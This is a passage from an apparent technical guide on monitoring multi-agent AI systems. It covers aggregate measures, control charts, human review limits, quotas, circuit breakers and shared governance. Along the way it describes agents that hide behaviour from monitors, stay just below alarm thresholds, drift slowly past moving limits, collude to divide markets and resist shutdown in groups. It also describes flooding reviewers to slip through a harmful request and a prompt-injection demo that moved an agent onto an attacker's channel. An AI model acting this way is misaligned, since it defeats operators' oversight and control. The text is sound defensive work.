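Bisconti and colleagues propose measures of how a fault spreads through the graph, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents or the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour. In Vaid's networks, cheating never spread to half the agents. An operator can calculate these figures only after somebody has identified the fault, so they are better for investigating a failure than for discovering one.

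### Measures for the whole group

The measures below can be taken without judging whether an agent's work is correct. Two of the examples, for waiting times and messages, are invented. The rest come from the database, the claims office and Anthropic's branch names.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand over capacity | (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ C | 700 calls a minute ÷ 600 = 1.17 |
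| Stock level and rate of change | S, and (S now − S earlier) ÷ time between | 1,200 calls left, falling by 400 an hour |
| Rejected requests | rejected ÷ received | 4,000 ÷ 4,600 = 87% |
| Repeated requests | repeats ÷ received | 3,600 ÷ 4,600 = 78% |
| Longest wait | time now − time of the oldest unmet request | 60 minutes |
| Same choice | agents making the most common choice ÷ agents choosing | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
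| Messages per completed task | messages sent ÷ tasks completed | 900 ÷ 3 = 300 |

**Demand** (dᵢ for agent i) has to include requests that the service turns away. A database that can answer at most 600 calls a minute looks equally busy whether agents send 600 or 4,600.

**The level of a stock** is much more informative alongside its rate of change. If the claims office has 1,200 calls left at 11 a.m. and is using 400 an hour, the budget will run out in three hours, which leaves time to react. This simple forecast overestimates how long a stock will last if it renews more slowly as it shrinks. In the earlier example with four agents, the stock began round 8 at 34.4 units and lost 3 in that round, which suggests that it would last more than 11 rounds, but it lasted seven.

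**Rejected and repeated requests** show how much of the traffic is useful. The figures in the table are for the tenth minute of the retry example, when only 1,000 of the 4,600 calls were new. Agents can also repeat requests that succeeded. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) identifies a pattern it calls Duplicate-Fetch, in which an agent uses a tool to get information that it already has and that hasn't changed. An assessment agent that rereads a fraud mark just before paying has a good reason to do so, because the mark may have changed. The log needs version numbers for shared records to distinguish such checks from duplicate fetches.

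**The longest wait** reveals agents that never get a turn. If nine agents each wait one minute for a file and the tenth is still waiting after an hour, the average wait for completed requests is only one minute because it leaves out the tenth agent.

**The share of agents making the same choice** should be compared with a baseline. Nine of ten agents approving a claim may only mean that most claims are valid, whereas 18 of 30 agents inventing the same name is remarkable. The operator can get the baseline from earlier logs or, as in testing, from independent agents.

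**Messages per completed task** rises when agents keep exchanging messages but complete few tasks. The ratio is undefined when no task has been completed, and the monitoring software should treat a long period without completed tasks as a warning. Shapira and colleagues write in one passage that the conversation between Ash and Flux went on for over a week until the owner stepped in, which conflicts with the duration of about an hour reported earlier. A running count of messages would have shown whether the agents were still talking.

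Operators can find some endless loops by reading the code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible cases. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of them. But a loop that comes from an instruction, such as the request to answer email when appropriate, may appear only once the agents are running. Wasted work may also produce no error message, as *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) points out about a group of three agents that answer questions. The paper links kinds of failure to measurements that can trigger a warning during a run.

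### What totals reveal

Suppose, as before, that each of ten agents makes 50 calls a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 20. All ten then rise to an average of 70, which is one standard deviation higher for each agent. An agent that hadn't changed would exceed 70 in about 16% of minutes, so a sensible alarm on a single agent would stay silent.

The total rises from 500 to 700. If the agents are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 63, so it has risen by 3.16 standard deviations. It has already passed the database's capacity of 600.

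In general, if n independent agents each have a standard deviation of σ and each rises by δ, the total rises by

√n × δ/σ

standard deviations. With 100 agents, an extra 6 calls each would move the total by 3 standard deviations, though nobody would notice 6 calls in one agent's log. The advantage is smaller when agents tend to be busy at the same time. At a correlation of 0.5, the rise to 700 is only 1.35 standard deviations.

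Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, uses a mathematical model of AI systems that keep adjusting themselves to prove that a joint alarm can detect changes that individual alarms miss. Each system has a score for how far it has moved from its approved state, and its alarm goes off if the score reaches twice its normal level. If a shared influence raises every score by half, no individual alarm goes off, but an alarm on the sum of the scores, set at 1.25 times the sum's normal level, does. In a simulation of ten systems, the joint alarm also went off when none of the individual alarms did.

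Part of this result comes from the choice of thresholds, since the sum and the individual scores rise by the same percentage. Adding the scores helps because chance variation partly cancels out, so the operator can set a tighter limit on the sum without many false alarms. It also requires no new data, because the individual checks already produce the scores.

In many organisations, nobody monitors the behaviour of the whole system. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example of 45 customer-service agents in three departments, where each department has its own monitoring team and its own idea of normal behaviour. A small change in all 45 agents could look unimportant to every team.

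Totals can also hide changes in individual agents. If one agent jumps from 50 calls a minute to 150, the increase is five standard deviations for that agent but only 1.6 for the total. An operator therefore needs alarms on individual agents as well as on the group.

### Control charts and false alarms

A control chart is a running plot of a measure with limits that mark when a change is too large to be ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, developed the method for factories about a century ago. The limits are usually

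average ± k × standard deviation,

where k is most often 3. For total demand in the example, they are 310 and 690 calls a minute. The lower limit is useful too, because a sudden drop may mean that agents have stopped working.

If the measure follows a normal distribution, it falls outside three-sigma limits by chance 0.27% of the time. Checking every minute, or 1,440 times a day, therefore gives about four false alarms a day. Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes. The table shows this effect for the rise from 500 to 700 calls, assuming that the agents are independent and that one minute's demand does not affect the next.

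| k | False alarms | Chance of detecting the rise in the first minute | Chance within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 a day | 88% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 4 a day | 56% | almost 100% |
| 4 | one every 11 days | 20% | 89% |
| 5 | one every 3 years | 3% | 29% |

For this change, k = 4 looks like a good compromise if the operator can accept a delay of a few minutes. The case for wider limits gets stronger as the operator monitors more measures. Twenty independent measures with three-sigma limits would produce 78 false alarms a day, which would take six and a half hours to investigate at five minutes each.

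Measures that change slowly don't need to be checked every minute. An hourly check of the reviewers' backlog, with a three-sigma alarm threshold, would give a false alarm about once every 15 days.

In real demand, busy minutes tend to follow busy minutes, so false alarms come in clusters, and extreme values may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. Before using a rule, the operator should apply it to several weeks of past logs and count how often it would have raised an alarm.

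Small, lasting changes call for a different chart. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations over time:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − 0.5).

Here z is the number of standard deviations the latest value is above the average. An alarm goes off when the sum passes about 5. If demand rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about 0.5 a minute, so the alarm goes off after about ten minutes. An ordinary chart with three-sigma limits would take about 44 minutes on average, because each new value has a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit.

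### Charting what agents know

Counting calls and messages doesn't show whether the agents' beliefs are changing. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, address this by charting the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions. The method has six steps:

1. At regular intervals, ask every agent the same questions.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
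3. Measure how much each agent's answers differ from every other agent's and from its own at other times. If X and Y are two such sets of numbers and M is the number of questions, the distance is ‖X − Y‖/M.
4. Give every agent at every time a position on a simple map, so that distances on the map match the measured distances as closely as possible. In the experiments, the map was a single line.
5. Compare the agents' positions as a group at each time with their positions at every other time, and use these differences to give each time a single value.
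6. Plot these values on a control chart.

The chart reduces hundreds of answers to a single point at each time. If most of the agents start giving different answers, the point moves.

In the main experiment, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, exchanged information about 50 questions. Each agent started with the answers to a different fifth of them. The correct answers to 40 questions never changed, while those to the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at each step, as a share price or the weather might. At every step, each agent picked another agent at random and asked it five questions.

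Agents that never replaced their existing answers ended with about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that accepted new answers did much better, but their answers kept changing, so the group never reached a fixed state.

A chart with a fixed baseline can raise false alarms when agents adapt to a change. Helm and colleagues calculated limits from steps 100 to 300 and kept them. The group then drifted outside the limits and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning what had changed. When the researchers recalculated the limits at each step from the previous 200 steps, most points stayed inside.

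Moving limits have the opposite weakness, because a lasting change becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the measure suddenly rises by four standard deviations and stays there. After 50 steps, a quarter of the 200-step window consists of new values. The window's average has risen by one of the original standard deviations, and the mix of old and new values has doubled its standard deviation. The new level is then only 1.5 of the wider standard deviations above the average, well inside the limits. Helm and colleagues ignore this widening in their approximation, so they overstate how long the alarm lasts. An agent that changes its behaviour slowly enough may never set off the alarm, and they suspect that no monitor can allow all honest learning and still catch every such agent.

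Compliant agents can drift unnoticed in the same way. If the assessment agents' payments for the same kind of damage grow by 1% a week, they are 68% higher after a year, yet they barely change from one week to the next. The claims office could keep a set of old claims for which experts have agreed the correct payments, and give them to the agents every month. The office could use these claims as a fixed standard for behaviour that shouldn't change, and moving limits for the rest.

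Several limits matter for anyone who wants to use the method:

- The researchers calculated the maps from all the steps at once, including later ones. Live monitoring would have to fix the maps in advance with data from a reference period, and any fault in that period would become part of the standard.
- The chart shows that the group has changed, but not which agent changed or whether the change is harmful.
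- All the agents in the main experiment could talk to each other, used one model and had a simple memory. Real groups have uneven links and use tools.
- The method covers only answers to questions. A database can overload while every agent's answers stay the same.

The number of answers required is another concern, since asking 50 agents 50 questions takes 2,500 answers for every point on the chart. In simulations with up to 100,000 agents, Helm and colleagues kept this number manageable by questioning a fixed panel of 100 agents every ten steps. However, their panel always included a misbehaving agent, which a real sample might not. These simulations also replaced the language model with a simple rule, as did the 100 repetitions used to estimate how often alarms go off.

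### Alarms set from capacity

A control chart shows whether behaviour has changed, but not whether the system can cope. In the database example, the upper three-sigma limit is 690 calls a minute and the capacity is 600, so the database could be overloaded for long periods without triggering an alarm. With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, the limit would rise to about 945 because the usual behaviour would already include large swings.

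The operator could set the alarm at 600 instead, but independent agents exceed 600 in 5.7% of minutes, or about 82 times a day. An alarm at 540, to give some warning, would go off in about a quarter of all minutes. These alarms would be accurate, since the database is close to its limit, but people would soon ignore them. The alarms are evidence that the system needs more capacity or lower limits.

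If short overloads are harmless, an average over ten minutes works better. Its standard deviation is 20 calls if the minutes are independent, so an alarm threshold of 560 is three standard deviations above normal. The average would exceed 560 by chance for about two minutes a day. If demand rises to 700, the average usually passes 560 within about four minutes. But the average would not reveal a burst that overloads the database for ten seconds.

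An operator who sets alarms from capacity still needs alarms set from past behaviour. If the fraud agent normally marks 30 claims a day and suddenly marks none, a capacity alarm won't go off, because no resource is near its limit. Capacity alarms are also unreliable if the capacity figure is wrong, and that figure is uncertain for human reviewers. But an alarm set from past behaviour can miss a failure that was already under way when the operator collected the data.

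### Agents that adapt to the measures

A measure can lose its value once agents have a reason to improve it. An agent whose instructions reward completed claims may close claims too early or split one claim into three, either of which lowers the number of messages per completed task. The operator can guard against this by also checking results that are harder for agents to influence, such as how many claims customers reopen.

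The risk is greater if the agents' developer trains them on the monitoring results. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its messages may learn to behave better, but it may also learn to hide what it is doing. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitoring scores, and the content of messages between agents, out of any reward or training signal, although the developer then gives up information that could have improved the agents.

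Agents that receive no further training can still adapt through memory. If they can read the alarm thresholds, they may save notes advising them to stay just below those thresholds, and the alarms would then reveal little. Keeping thresholds out of the agents' files makes this less likely. The database's count of calls is also harder to distort than a count the agents keep.

### Reviewers as a bottleneck

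Suppose 50 agents each send 12 requests for approval an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one properly. This makes

50 × 12 × 2 = 1,200 minutes of work an hour,

enough to occupy 20 reviewers without a break. The operator needs more than 20 in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and people need rest.

If there are only ten reviewers and they keep spending two minutes on each request, 300 requests an hour go unanswered, and after eight hours there is an obvious backlog of 2,400. If the reviewers speed up to one minute per request, the queue stays short and approvals per hour double, so a manager could mistake the loss of scrutiny for an improvement.

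The length of the queue is therefore not enough on its own. Reid and colleagues suggest also tracking the age of waiting requests, approvals per hour, the time spent on each approval, and how often reviewers escalate or overrule a decision. A low rate of overruling could mean that the agents are usually right or that the reviewers have stopped checking the requests. To find out which, the operator can plant known errors among the requests. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 when they have plenty of time but only 11 under their normal workload, the workload is probably too high.

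A good review takes more than time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers must be able to see what is happening for themselves, whereas current agents choose how to present their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In the claims office, a reviewer should see the original invoice as well as the assessment agent's summary of it.

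Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 cases, at two minutes per review, that is about 13 hours of work for the first system and 10 for the second. An operator choosing between models should measure the review they require as well as their accuracy.

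Sending more actions to human reviewers can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The test set had 125 possible actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer received all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest.

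The result assumes that people tire in this way, and the simulated reviewer never rests, so the best share to review in a real office could be quite different. Turan also shows how an attacker could hide a harmful request among harmless ones. When the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. This can happen without an attacker, because a large group of compliant agents can produce 50 harmless requests in a few minutes.

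Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and saving human reviewers for the rest. This helps, but the operator has to judge the risk of the actions together as well as individually. Each compensation payment in Ma and colleagues' experiment might count as low-risk, so the rule should send the next payment to a person when the customer's total is close to the cap.

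Human review can be too slow even when reviewers have time to spare. In the retry example, 4,000 rejected calls piled up within 10 minutes, so an alarm that waits 15 minutes for a person's decision can't prevent the backlog. The operator needs an automatic response for failures that develop this fast.

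## Setting limits and stopping a failure in progress

An operator can prepare two kinds of automatic response. Limits on shared resources apply all the time and make overload less likely. A circuit breaker slows or halts activity only when an aggregate measure crosses a threshold. However, a limit can leave capacity idle, and a halt can leave agents that depend on each other unable to continue.

### Ways to share a limited resource

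| Measure | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Demand stays within capacity if the quotas add up to no more than capacity | Shares that agents don't use stay idle |
| Quotas that move with demand | Busy agents can use idle capacity, and the total stays within a known capacity | Something has to count everyone's use as it happens |
| Prices | Nothing firm, since agents may pay and overload the resource anyway | Useful work with a small budget may lose out |
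| Queue with admission control | Only a set number of requests run at once | Agents wait, sometimes without end |
| Forum for agreeing on conventions | Nothing, unless something enforces the agreement | Extra messages, and a channel for collusion |

Fixed quotas waste the most capacity when demand is uneven. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for six customers to share a simulated service that accepts 60 requests a second. Each customer had one of three priority levels, and those with the lowest priority had the most jobs running. In the last column of the table, 1 means that every customer got the same fraction of its entitlement.

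| Method | Successful requests a second | Rejected requests | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a rejection | 55.5 | 23.2% | 0.60 |
| Fixed quotas | 35.4 | 1.2% | 0.67 |
| Shared gate | 49.6 | 4.1% | 0.89 |

The gate checks each request against one shared count before sending it, and lets customers use capacity that others leave idle. Fixed quotas delivered 14 fewer requests a second, probably because the high-priority customers had the largest quotas and too few jobs to fill them. The software that applied the quotas also slowed every call, which may explain part of the gap. Plain retrying looks better here than it would in practice because the simulated service, unlike major providers, didn't count rejected requests towards its limit.

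A quota also has to count the right units. AI services usually limit both requests and tokens. When one customer sent long requests and two sent short ones, the first customer got 1.76 times its fair share with plain retrying and 0.99 times with the gate, which counted both requests and tokens.

If the shared count becomes unavailable, the gate lets every request through. That is sensible for a call limit, since the provider still enforces its own limit. A gate that blocks unchecked payments should instead block every payment when its check is unavailable.

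Queues need some protection for agents that wait too long. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) found that queueing and starvation often caused the worst slowdowns among agents that shared a model service. Its scheduler makes exceptions to the admission rule for starved agents. Together with other changes, this improved worst-case fairness by 44.4% on average, while throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of the usual level.

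The quota for a renewable stock should change with the size of the stock. In the earlier example, four agents took 3 units each per round until nothing was left. Suppose that from round 8, when the stock held 34.4 units and grew by 9, the agents together could take only 80% of each round's growth. In that round, each would get 1.8 units, and the stock would rise by 1.8 instead of falling by 3.

In an experiment with three agents queueing for a processor, Huang and colleagues set a price of $80 for moving another agent to the front. The alliance that had shut out the second agent then lasted only briefly, and the researchers counted fewer failures. But in the pattern they describe, only the first agent finished its whole job. The third finished one stage, and the four cheap hours that remained were too few for the second agent's six-hour first stage. The group completed one job, compared with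 two when the move was free. Huang and colleagues tested only one price, so a lower one might have worked better.

Anthropic suggested a forum for the flooded job queue but didn't test it. Its game-building agents had a forum, and those on older models still made changes that conflicted with each other.

### Raising limits slowly and cutting them fast

Sometimes nobody knows a service's capacity, or the capacity keeps changing. Agents can then find their shares by trial, with a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). Computers have used it since the 1980s to avoid overloading the internet. Each agent's limit changes as follows:

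- if there is no overload, new limit = old limit + a
- if there is an overload, new limit = old limit × b, where b is less than 1

Suppose the ten agents in the running example start with unequal limits and always use them in full. The database can handle 600 calls a minute, and all the agents get a signal when the database rejects a call. Let a be 5 calls a minute and b be 0.5.

| Minute | Agent 1's limit | Limit of each other agent | Total demand | What happens next |
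|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 50 | 560 | Every limit rises by 5 |
| 2 | 115 | 55 | 610 | Every limit halves |
| 3 | 57.5 | 27.5 | 305 | Limits rise by 5 a minute until minute 9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 605 | Every limit halves |
| 10 | 43.75 | 28.75 | 302.5 | Limits start rising again |

The gap between agent 1's limit and the others' stays the same while limits rise, but each cut halves it, from 60 to 30 to 15. The limits therefore become nearly equal without anyone comparing them.

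Unlike fixed limits of 60 calls each, AIMD does not guarantee that demand stays within capacity, because it raises the limits until demand exceeds capacity. It also leaves capacity unused after each cut, so from minute 3 to minute 9 the database answers about 76% of the calls it could. Cutting limits to 70% of their previous value instead of 50% would raise this to about 86%, but demand would then exceed capacity every five minutes instead of every seven.

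The rule suits resources for which a small overrun does little harm, such as a service that just rejects a few calls when it goes over its limit. It is a poor choice for the cap on a customer's compensation, because the office can't easily take back an overpayment, and for a renewable stock, where problems may not be visible until the stock is nearly empty.

### HiveMind

HiveMind manages AI agents with the methods operating systems use to share one processor among many programs. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026, *HIVEMIND*) built it after an incident on 15 April 2026, when they ran 11 coding agents on one account with an AI provider. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had been spaced five seconds apart.

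HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider, so the agents themselves need no changes. It does the following:

- It limits how many requests run at once and adjusts this number by AIMD, treating slow responses as well as errors as signs of overload.
- It holds requests back when the provider's allowance is nearly used up.
- It gives each agent a token budget, warns the agent at 85%, and at 100% saves the agent's state and stops it.
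- It serves urgent tasks first, and shorter ones first among equally urgent tasks.
- It repeats failed requests itself after growing, partly random delays, so the agent gets a slow answer instead of an error.

In tests on a simulated service, none of the agents failed in the five-agent test, with or without HiveMind. In the six tests with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. However, the baseline was weak because the simulated agents seem not to have retried on their own. Kosorin and colleagues' study offers a fairer comparison because its customers did retry.

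Retries mattered most when Agyemang and colleagues repeated a test of 11 agents with parts of HiveMind switched off. Seven agents failed without retries, and nine failed when all HiveMind did was limit the number of simultaneous requests. None failed with everything switched on, but two had failed in the main test of the same scenario, so small differences in these results could be due to chance.

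In tests on two real model servers running locally, every agent finished with or without HiveMind, so these tests don't show that it prevents failures. HiveMind added less than 3 milliseconds of delay per request. It doesn't stop two agents from writing to the same file. Preventing this requires a separate remedy, such as locks that agents take in a fixed order.

### Whether instructions are enough

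Telling the agents to share fairly may not be enough, because Huang and colleagues found that warnings were often too weak unless the environment enforced them.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a written rule with an enforced one in a companion paper to *Institutional AI*. In each market, two agents ran competing firms and decided how much to make of two products. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it, so both could earn more if each made only one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with public rules enforced by separate software.

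The software checked the published quantities for signs that the firms had divided the market. A flagged firm first got a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. It could return to good standing by competing again. Every round, the agents got a notice that listed their status and how to recover.

Severe market division occurred in 50% of markets without rules, 44% of those with the written ban and 6% of those with enforcement. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, division was worse on average with the written ban than without rules.

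The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Better detection allows milder penalties. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100, the penalty must cost at least $250 when the chance of a penalty is 40%, and at least $1,000 when the chance is 10%.

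The threat of fines alone didn't keep the agents in line. Firms received 427 fines, nearly five per market, so much of the effect probably came from repeated correction. The software also penalised much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score the results, so the experiment is good evidence that agents respond to penalties on the measured behaviour, but weaker evidence that customers were better off. Each market had only two firms, and newer models have overtaken the small ones used.

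Instructions sometimes work, as the rule about forks did against deadlock, so an operator can reasonably try one first and test it. But if a limit has to hold every time, the database or payment system should block the action, whatever the agent decides.

### What carries over from Ostrom's commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared how people set and enforce rules for shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. She identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to meet, several of which apply to agents with some changes.

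Users need clear boundaries, which *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) explains as defining the resource and who may use it. Boundaries are harder to set for agents, because an agent that can start copies of itself could multiply a per-agent quota. The quota should therefore belong to the person or team that runs the agents.

Monitoring agents is easier than monitoring people in one respect, because a database can count every call, while people who share a fishery have to watch each other's boats. That count also lets the database enforce a quota by refusing further calls once an agent has used its share. Software has more trouble judging whether the calls served any purpose.

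Graduated sanctions start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that other users or accountable officials should apply them. A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent has information about it when it next acts, and some agents keep no memory between tasks. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) therefore separates deterrence from containment. Cutting an offender's call rate limits the damage even if the agent has no record of the penalty, and also alerts the agent's operator. The paper also recommends letting agents look up their status.

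The same conditions may help with shared information. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes, as a design hypothesis, boundaries between private and shared memory, a version history for monitoring, and a person or formal process to settle disputes.

Ostrom also found that the people affected by rules should help make them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested whether agents could do so. Five agents shared a simulated fishery, wrote rules as short programs and voted on them, and software enforced the rules that passed. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of runs in which the group lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. With 40 runs per condition, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

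When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, self-government made almost no difference. With it, 2.5% of runs succeeded, compared with zero without it. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but when the preview of a rule named the agent to be removed, the rule passed only 1.6% of the time across the main runs. A starting reserve of 100 units, which agents could vote to share out, raised the share of successful runs to 27.5%.

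For an operator, switching off a low-priority agent is usually much less serious than exile is in this game. It still makes sense to decide before a shortage which agents stop first, and to let the agents negotiate only over ordinary use.

### Five responses to an alarm

When limits fail to prevent a problem, the operator can respond in several ways.

| Response | Example in the claims office | Main risk |
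|---|---|---|
| Slow | Halve every agent's call limit | Work piles up |
| Pause | Let each agent finish its current step and then wait | A paused agent may keep a record locked |
| Isolate | Stop the fraud agent from writing marks, but keep it running for inspection | Agents that need its marks wait or guess |
| Roll back | Restore the fraud marks to their state at 10 a.m. | Correct later work disappears, and payments stay sent |
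| Halt | Withdraw all four agents' access | Customers wait, and some tasks stay half done |

The right intervention depends on the kind of failure. Slowing the agents is often enough for an overload. If a false fraud mark is spreading, slowing them only delays the harm, so the operator should first isolate the agent that wrote it. A rollback before the agent is isolated may achieve little, because it can write the same mark again. The operator also has to correct the agents' memory files, or the error may return.

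Operators should be able to stop agents without the agents' cooperation, because agents that accept a shutdown when alone may resist it in a group. Software outside the agents should therefore revoke their access and end any background programs they started.

Halting an agent in the middle of a task can leave other agents stuck. If the assessment agent stops while editing a customer's record, the letters agent can't open that record. Database locks that expire after a few minutes prevent this. It is worse if the assessment agent halts after sending a payment but before recording it, because it may pay the customer again when it restarts. If each payment has a unique number and the agent reuses that number when it retries, the bank can reject the duplicate.

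### Choosing a threshold

A threshold has to leave enough time and capacity for the response to work. In the claims office, four busy agents make 400 calls an hour and exhaust the daily budget by 2 p.m. The fraud agent needs 100 calls an hour until 5 p.m. At 1 p.m. there are 400 calls left, which is exactly what the fraud agent needs for the last four hours. A circuit breaker should therefore stop the other three agents' calls when

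calls left = 100 × hours until 5 p.m.

Fraud checks can then continue all afternoon. If the breaker took ten minutes to act, the other agents would use another 50 calls in that time, so the breaker would have to start earlier.

The threshold for intervening should also depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Slowing agents for a minute does little harm, so the threshold for that can be low, while a halt needs stronger evidence. HiveMind's circuit breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. In the market experiment, the software rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough, and it suspended firms only 12 times.

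The threshold for resuming should be lower than the one for stopping. If the database slows its agents at 600 calls a minute and releases them at 599, it may switch back and forth every minute. Releasing them at 500 makes this less likely.

### Lessons from stock-market circuit breakers

American exchanges agreed to install circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. During a large fall in prices, these would first restrict computer-driven trades and eventually halt all trading. *Critical Market Crashes* sets out the arguments for them. A halt gives brokers time to get new instructions or more money from clients. It also makes clear that a market can absorb only so much selling at once.

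The main argument against circuit breakers is that traders may rush to sell before a halt stops them. This is called the magnet effect: a price near the threshold moves towards it faster. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports signs of this effect in Chinese trading data, and cites a finding that trading volume and volatility rise rapidly after a halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it stopped trading on two of the first four days.

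Price limits, a related rule that caps how far a share price may move, have mixed evidence behind them. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes research on the Tehran exchange in which large institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did. It also cites a study that found limits on falling prices worked quite well.

France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers during the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest total losses. This casts doubt on whether trading halts prevent crashes, but it is weak evidence that halts make crashes worse, because those markets may have differed in other ways. The strongest evidence for halts may be the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices began to recover after a five-second pause. On the same day, uncoordinated pauses by individual firms did harm. A short pause that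 applies to everyone may therefore be safer than many separate ones.

Agents could produce a magnet effect too. Suppose the three agents that the claims office cuts off at 1 p.m. have access to the rule and double their hourly calls to get more in before the cut-off. They then make the same 1,200 calls in two hours instead of four, and the cut-off comes at 11 a.m. The office can remove the reason to rush by reserving 800 calls for the fraud agent and giving each of the others a fixed quota of 400.

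Agents that know the thresholds might learn to stay just inside them. Pierucci and colleagues, who published their thresholds, acknowledge this risk. The magnet effect is another reason to hide thresholds. But a secret rule is a poor deterrent, and agents can't plan for a limit they don't know about. A reasonable compromise is to tell agents their quotas and the penalties for misconduct, but not the exact alarm levels.

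### Restarting without a surge

Work accumulates while agents are stopped. If the database closes for ten minutes while agents produce 500 calls a minute, 5,000 calls are waiting when it reopens. If they all arrive in the first minute along with 500 new ones, the database rejects 4,900 of them, and the circuit breaker may open again. Admitting 100 old calls a minute alongside the new ones avoids this and clears the backlog in 50 minutes.

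Ten seconds after HiveMind's circuit breaker opens and blocks requests, HiveMind sends one trial request. If it succeeds, requests resume with a reduced limit on how many can run at once, and the limit rises gradually by AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease). If it fails, the breaker opens again. The gradual rise matters as much as the trial because one successful request shows that the service is working, but not that it can handle a full load.

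Some of the waiting work will also be out of date, so agents should reread the records they rely on before acting. The operator can discard requests that agents no longer need.

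## Monitoring and responsibility when agents belong to different organisations

Quotas and circuit breakers work only if someone can measure the agents' total use of a resource and has the authority to restrict it. A company that owns every agent can do both. When the agents belong to several companies, each company usually sees only its own agents and can't stop anyone else's.

### Who can see the totals and who can act

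Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation owns every agent. In the second, several organisations have agreed on rules or joined a platform that sets them. In the third, which their report calls an open environment, agents meet on the public internet and no authority covers them all.

| Setting | Example | Who can see the totals | Who can act |
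|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | An insurer's four claims agents | The insurer | The insurer can limit or stop every agent |
| Shared rules | Ten companies' agents use one supplier's database | The supplier; each company sees only its own use | The supplier can limit everyone's use; each company can stop its own agent |
| Open environment | Agents with unknown owners use many public websites and tools | Nobody; each website sees only its own traffic | Each website can turn agents away; each owner can stop its own |

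An agent can move to a new setting without its owner deciding that it should. A customer's assistant might ask the insurer's letters agent to continue a conversation on an outside messaging service, where the insurer keeps no records. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over a new chat connection. Restricting agents to an approved list of services makes such moves much harder.

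### What shared monitoring needs

Suppose the ten agents in the running example belong to ten companies, and a supplier runs the database. The supplier can count the calls on its own, but it needs the companies' cooperation to find out why demand rose and who should be held responsible.

Each agent needs an identity that others can check and trace to an accountable owner. Otherwise a company can get round its quota by registering more agents, which is known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents but could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person.

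The companies' records also have to fit together. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its part of the log with a cryptographic key, so that others can detect later changes. A signature commits the company to its account, but doesn't prove that an action happened. If both companies record message hashes, these can link the two accounts.

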